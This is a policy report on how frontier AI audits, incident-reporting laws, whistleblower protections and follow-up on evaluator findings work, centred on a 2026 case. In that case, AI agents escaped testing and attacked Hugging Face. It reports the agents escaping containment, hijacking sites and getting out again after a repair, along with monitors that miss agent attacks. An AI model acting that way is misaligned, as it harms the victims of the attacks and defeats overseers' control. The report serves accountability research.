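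Arnold and Llerena think materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy, because the attack was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. One could reply that the statute's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and that hundreds of agents had carried one out. Goyal and colleagues' conclusion is defensible but too firm, since each element of the clause is open to argument.

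A reporting rule shouldn't need this much interpretation. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials need reports to find out whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous, but under this clause the developer has to know the answer before it can tell whether it must report.

Even from a mandatory report, the public would have learned almost nothing. Such a report must give the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. California exempts these reports from public records requests and, from 2027, will publish only anonymised, aggregated information each year.

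The European code is much broader and covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, even if nobody is hurt. A signatory must report a breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, so a signatory in its position would have had until 25 July to send an initial report describing the harm, the chain of events and its response. However, the report would have gone to the AI Office and any relevant national authorities, and the Commission could not yet enforce the rules.

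### Models the public never hears about

The state laws require a public report on a model only if the developer deploys it, which they define as making it available to third parties for purposes other than development or evaluation. The unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack therefore needed no public report. California does receive a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on risk assessments with no minimum requirements, a company has a reason to do fewer or less thorough assessments.

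The threshold of 10²⁶ operations creates a similar gap. A developer that learned to train equally capable models with less computing power could keep them outside the state laws. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a threshold ten times lower, which could cover too many models. The experts who led the code's drafting had 5 to 15 companies in mind, but warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

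### Federal reviews behind closed doors

The September 2026 accord should put auditors into companies a year before Illinois does, since its six signatories have agreed to hire them by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that each company must also form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by the same date. The companies agreed on the deadline with a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The accord sets no date for the audit to finish, so a company could meet the deadline just by signing a contract.

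The government also reviews models itself. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and showed it to selected companies. Three sources told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The order also makes the tests of models' hacking ability classified.

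*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, had asked for the framework's release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to basic rules such as which models the government reviews and who else gets early access.

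The public may also see fewer results. Officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed this in June from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The centre was still expected to test models and share results within government.

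Congress could replace these arrangements with binding rules. Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act is among the proposals before Congress. A federal law could also weaken state laws, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Illinois will let developers follow a federal rule in place of its act only if that rule requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own, though Congress could override that condition.

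### Should audits be compulsory?

Arnold and Llerena point out that under a voluntary system, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. British MPs could ask Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report only because Anthropic had agreed to the assessment. A legal duty would remove much of the advantage of secrecy. It would also help enforce the other rules. SB 53 forbids a developer to break its own framework or mislead the public about following it, but gives the state no routine way to discover violations.

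Illinois's audit requirement remains contentious among some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. One serious objection is that the act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no accepted standard for a rigorous AI audit exists yet. Existing auditing standards can guide an auditor on independence and gathering evidence, but they offer little help in deciding whether a developer tried hard enough to bring out a model's dangerous abilities.

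There are also too few auditors. California's abandoned requirement would have given the profession until 2030 to grow. Illinois gives it until 2028 and, unlike the EU code, makes no exception for a developer that can't find an auditor. Illinois does let a firm qualify through experience of contracting with technical experts, so a large accounting firm could do audits with a few specialists. This would increase the supply of auditors, but the specialists would need enough authority within the firm to challenge a developer's technical claims.

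Critics can also reasonably fear that audits will become box-ticking. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework may confirm that it held the meetings and filed the documents it promised, without asking whether these steps made the models safer. Readers might then take a clean report as evidence of safety, which would be worse than having no report.

The cost to smaller firms is a weaker objection to the Illinois act, because companies with revenue of $500 million or less don't need an audit. Larger companies could find it expensive to comply with many different state laws, and Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three existing laws share most of their definitions and structure. Much of the work a company does to comply with one should therefore also be usable for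 the others.

These objections are good reasons to start with what auditors already know how to check, such as who can copy the weights and whether the company ran the tests it promised. The Illinois act mostly does this. Its more serious weakness is that the state has no right to the full report, and legislators could fix that with a short amendment.

### Proposals for California

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published a guide in November 2026 to putting SB 53 into practice. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they claim. They say California needs to do three things:

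- strengthen the organisations and methods available for evaluating AI;
- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents;
- prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make progress much faster.

One of the writers has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

The proposals address gaps in SB 53, which relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. It requires no audits, and it gives the state office no power of its own to inspect a company or demand its records. More evaluators would help only if developers were required to give them access.

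Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. To limit the burden, a company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and a full account later. Officials would also have the power to investigate, since they often can't know what to ask until after a serious event.

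New York's new office could use its rule-making power to require more detailed reports after an incident, but it probably couldn't widen the definition of an incident, because the statute sets it. California's Department of Technology must make the first of its annual recommendations by 1 January 2027 on how the state's law should define the models and developers it covers. Its assignment doesn't include the definition of an incident.

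## What happens after a finding

A law can require a developer to hire an auditor and publish part of the report, but neither step fixes the problems the auditor finds. Someone with authority has to accept the finding, then spend money or delay a product because of it.

### Who can force a change

Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring misses one kind of attack by its AI agents. The engineers who run the monitor hear about it first, and they can accept the finding or argue that the attack is unrealistic. If they accept it, a manager decides who will repair the monitor and whether the agents may keep running in the meantime. The board usually gets involved only if managers refuse to repair the monitor or the repair would delay a release. People outside the company can act only if they learn of the problem.

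| Who | What they can do | Can they read the full report? |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Repair the fault, restrict the model, delay its release | Yes |
| Board | Overrule or dismiss managers | Yes, if it knows to ask |
| Regulator | In the EU, demand access or recall a model; in the US states, mainly seek fines | The EU's AI Office gets the developer's own report almost complete; the states get summaries or redacted versions |
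| Attorney general | Subpoena documents and sue | Only if the company complies or a court makes it |
| Court | Order disclosure, forbid a practice, impose penalties | Yes, and it can keep the report sealed |
| Customers | Stop buying, or demand changes in a contract | Rarely, though a large one could negotiate |
| Insurers | Raise the price of cover or refuse it | Only if they make it a condition of cover |
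| Press | Bring the finding to everyone else's attention | Only through a leak |

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony but points out that the reasons for the delays aren't public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an external evaluator's finding contributed to either one. The committee's members work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff. It also isn't known whether anyone told them, before the attack on Hugging Face, about the agents' earlier escapes.

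The consequence of a finding also depends on which promise the company broke. OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The older one commits it to working with outside evaluators and also covers models used only inside the company. The newer one, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, applies largely to released models and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. Not For Private Gain notes that breaking the newer framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under California's SB 53. An evaluator who caught OpenAI breaking only the older framework might embarrass the company without giving the state a case under that law.

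Even an official with legal powers can wait a long time for evidence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September 2026 and announced a lawsuit on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). No court has tested these allegations. The heading of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's unfair competition law and a provision on public nuisance. These older laws may let the state avoid much of the argument over whether the attack was a reportable incident under SB 53.

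Individual legislators have even less power. Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that OpenAI had answered its August questions about the incidents but had not released the logs the office requested.

Customers and insurers have so far played little visible part in responding to audit findings, but they could do more. Business software companies commonly show customers a detailed security audit under a confidentiality agreement, and insurers often refuse to cover hacking losses at firms that lack basic protections. A hospital chain could ask an AI developer for a similar audit, and an insurer could ask for basic protections before agreeing to cover the developer.

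### How often companies visibly respond

The best count of what follows a published finding comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They kept the 211 findings that were adverse, rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

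Casper and colleagues next checked whether the company had responded to each finding. They counted only specific and proportionate measures, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments responded a little more often, taking up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

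Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of serious findings that were counted as leading to no action. A company would count as having done nothing if it repaired a fault quietly or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator. A company might also have known about the fault already, or have replaced the model by the time the report came out. The sample also leaves out findings that evaluators gave companies privately, which may be the ones that companies act on most readily.

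The other 25 findings need similar caution, because a company can credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned, and a documented safeguard may not work. The study measures how often an outsider can see that a finding made a difference, and by that measure the record is poor. If companies do respond to most findings, they could easily show it.

### A quick repair and an open disagreement

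In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf, and found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined these with a trick for hijacking the agent could control the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. In September, OpenAI reported that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

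METR's criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research had less effect. Anthropic reworded the section but did not supply the missing evidence, and it kept Claude Opus 4.6 on sale. This was defensible, since METR came to accept the conclusion for other reasons.

The differences between the two findings probably matter more than the differences between the companies. OpenAI's engineers could run the attack themselves, fix the flaws with little effort and check whether the attack still worked. Anthropic would have needed a better way to measure how much AI speeds up research, which nobody has, and no single test would have shown that it had succeeded. If this pattern is general, companies will respond fastest to narrow technical faults, while doubts about whether a model is safe enough to release will remain unresolved for months.

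An actual attack led to more change than either finding did. After the Hugging Face incident, and a preliminary judgement that its next model might have critical hacking ability, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards, revise its older safety framework and take steps to slow training in the meantime. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI should not need an incident before it updates a framework meant to prevent them.

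### What staff see that auditors don't

An auditor who reads the minutes of 50 of a company's 2,000 meetings, picked at random, has a 2.5% chance of reading about any particular one, and no chance if nobody took minutes. The staff who were at the meeting know what happened, and they also know which test a manager cancelled and which objection was cut from a document before the final draft.

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to the company, and the lawmakers relied on The New York Times. The outside investigation of the attack could hardly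 have found this exchange because its terms did not cover it. The lawmakers also say that OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered Casar in August.

Staff can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and most see only part of the company. So an auditor should treat a tip as a reason to look for records, as a financial auditor would.

### Protection in law and in practice

OpenAI's employees have complained for years about limits on speaking out. In June 2024, when insiders called publicly for better protection, the company pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. A month later, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company's allegedly restrictive nondisclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). By July 2025, OpenAI was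 the only company graded in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that had published its whistleblowing policy.

A policy or a hotline helps only if people trust it. Legal protection depends heavily on whom an employee tells. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, says existing law generally protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but does not protect those who go to the press or a private third party.

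An external evaluator is normally a private third party, so an employee who volunteers a problem to METR may have less protection than one who reports it to the state, even though METR is more likely to understand it. Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. Caution is reasonable because any organisation could call itself a safety group and collect trade secrets. A narrower rule would avoid this by protecting only staff who speak to an auditor that the law requires or that the company has given access.

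Even a protected employee may struggle to win a case. The law forbids a company from dismissing someone because of a disclosure, but the company can usually give another reason, and a court may take years to decide which reason was the real one.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact there. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

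OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no specifics. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the attack. The company suspected a leak of model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, and one of its engineers had recently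 been arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak reports being told, orally but not in writing, that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang was told that the reason was access to an executive's email. Wang says the company had granted this access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not acted on a request to remove it. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they said that the abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak and might serve as a reason to end or restrict METR's work.

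The accounts conflict on whether anyone broke the rules, and there isn't enough public evidence to settle it. Disappearing messages could conceal a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI did not end METR's work. In November it announced a new assessment by METR, though with narrower access than Altman had promised in September.

Whoever is right, employees who saw METR's main contact lose their job, without learning which rule that person had broken, have reason to say less to the next evaluator. OpenAI could reduce the damage by letting someone independent examine the evidence and publish a short conclusion, and by telling staff exactly what they may discuss with evaluators.

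### How a published audit can mislead

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), citing research by Groves and colleagues, reports that only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in the first six months.

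Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 paper, *Null Compliance*, and found audit reports from 18 of them, less than 5%. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or might have ignored the law.

This discretion can also bias which audits are published. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 get good results and 40 get bad ones. If the 40 decide that the law doesn't cover them, the public sees only the 60 good results. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for fairness in hiring, and suggested that employers' discretion might explain this. Voluntary audits of AI developers allow the same selection, especially when a company can withdraw in secret,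 as it could in METR's four-company exercise.

A narrow audit can also reassure people about things it never examined. The main measure under Local Law 144 is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 0.84, which looks acceptable. The required tests cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so the same tool could reject almost everyone over 50 without affecting the result. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a bad result and keep using the tool. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by two employees of a company that sells such audits, lists demographic coverage and data reliability among the law's problems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024)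 points out that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Two clean reports may therefore reflect very different amounts of work.

Brundage and colleagues found that AI developers' system cards often leave out how outside evaluators did their tests, and that developers frequently update their systems without giving evaluators access to the new version. A statement that outside experts tested the model may therefore refer to two days of work on a version that has since been replaced. Evaluators can reduce this problem by stating near the top of a report which version they tested and what change to the model would make the result out of date.

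### Does publicity improve conduct?

Supporters of publication argue that companies behave better when outsiders are watching. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed it only after independent researchers had. Within weeks, it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misaligned activity by its agents. Exposure may have helped prompt these alerts, though state and federal officials were also pressing the company at the time.

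Critics reply that making findings public penalises developers for being candid. OpenAI volunteered details of warnings its staff had missed before the Hugging Face attack, and California's complaint now accuses the company of having "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Some lawyers at other developers will respond by advising their clients to write less down.

Both effects are probably real. The Belfer Center's findings were all public, and most had no visible response, so publicity alone seems to have little effect. But the bad publicity did not stop OpenAI from sharing, either. It announced its embedded assessments on the day California announced its lawsuit. Companies have less to gain from silence where the law requires reports, and officials can also reduce the penalties for admitting mistakes. In the United States, for example, pilots who promptly report their own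 unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA scheme can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection excludes accidents and crimes.

### Closing a finding

Researchers at the Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal mechanisms for responding to findings and following up on them. American transport safety has a simple one. The National Transportation Safety Board cannot force the Department of Transportation to adopt its recommendations, but when it makes one to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must say in writing within 90 days whether the department will adopt it, and give reasons for any refusal.

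An AI developer could handle each serious finding in much the same way:

1. **A named owner.** One senior person is responsible for the repair and has the authority to stop the affected work. Before the Hugging Face attack, several groups at OpenAI each knew part of the problem.
2. **A deadline**, set by how much harm the fault could do. If the date passes, the finding goes to the board automatically, and then to any regulator with power over the matter.
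3. **A public response.** The company says whether it accepts the finding, what it will do and when it expects to finish.
4. **A re-check** by someone other than the people who made the repair.

Companies are most likely to skip the last step, because by then everyone wants the matter to be over. In July, OpenAI's agents got out again the day after the company resumed testing with a repaired server.

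A re-check should include attacks that the repair team has never seen. If the monitor catches all 40 new attacks that an evaluator tries, it could still miss up to about 7% of attacks of that kind, at 95% confidence. The evaluator should publish that figure with the result, so that readers don't assume a closed finding means the problem is solved.
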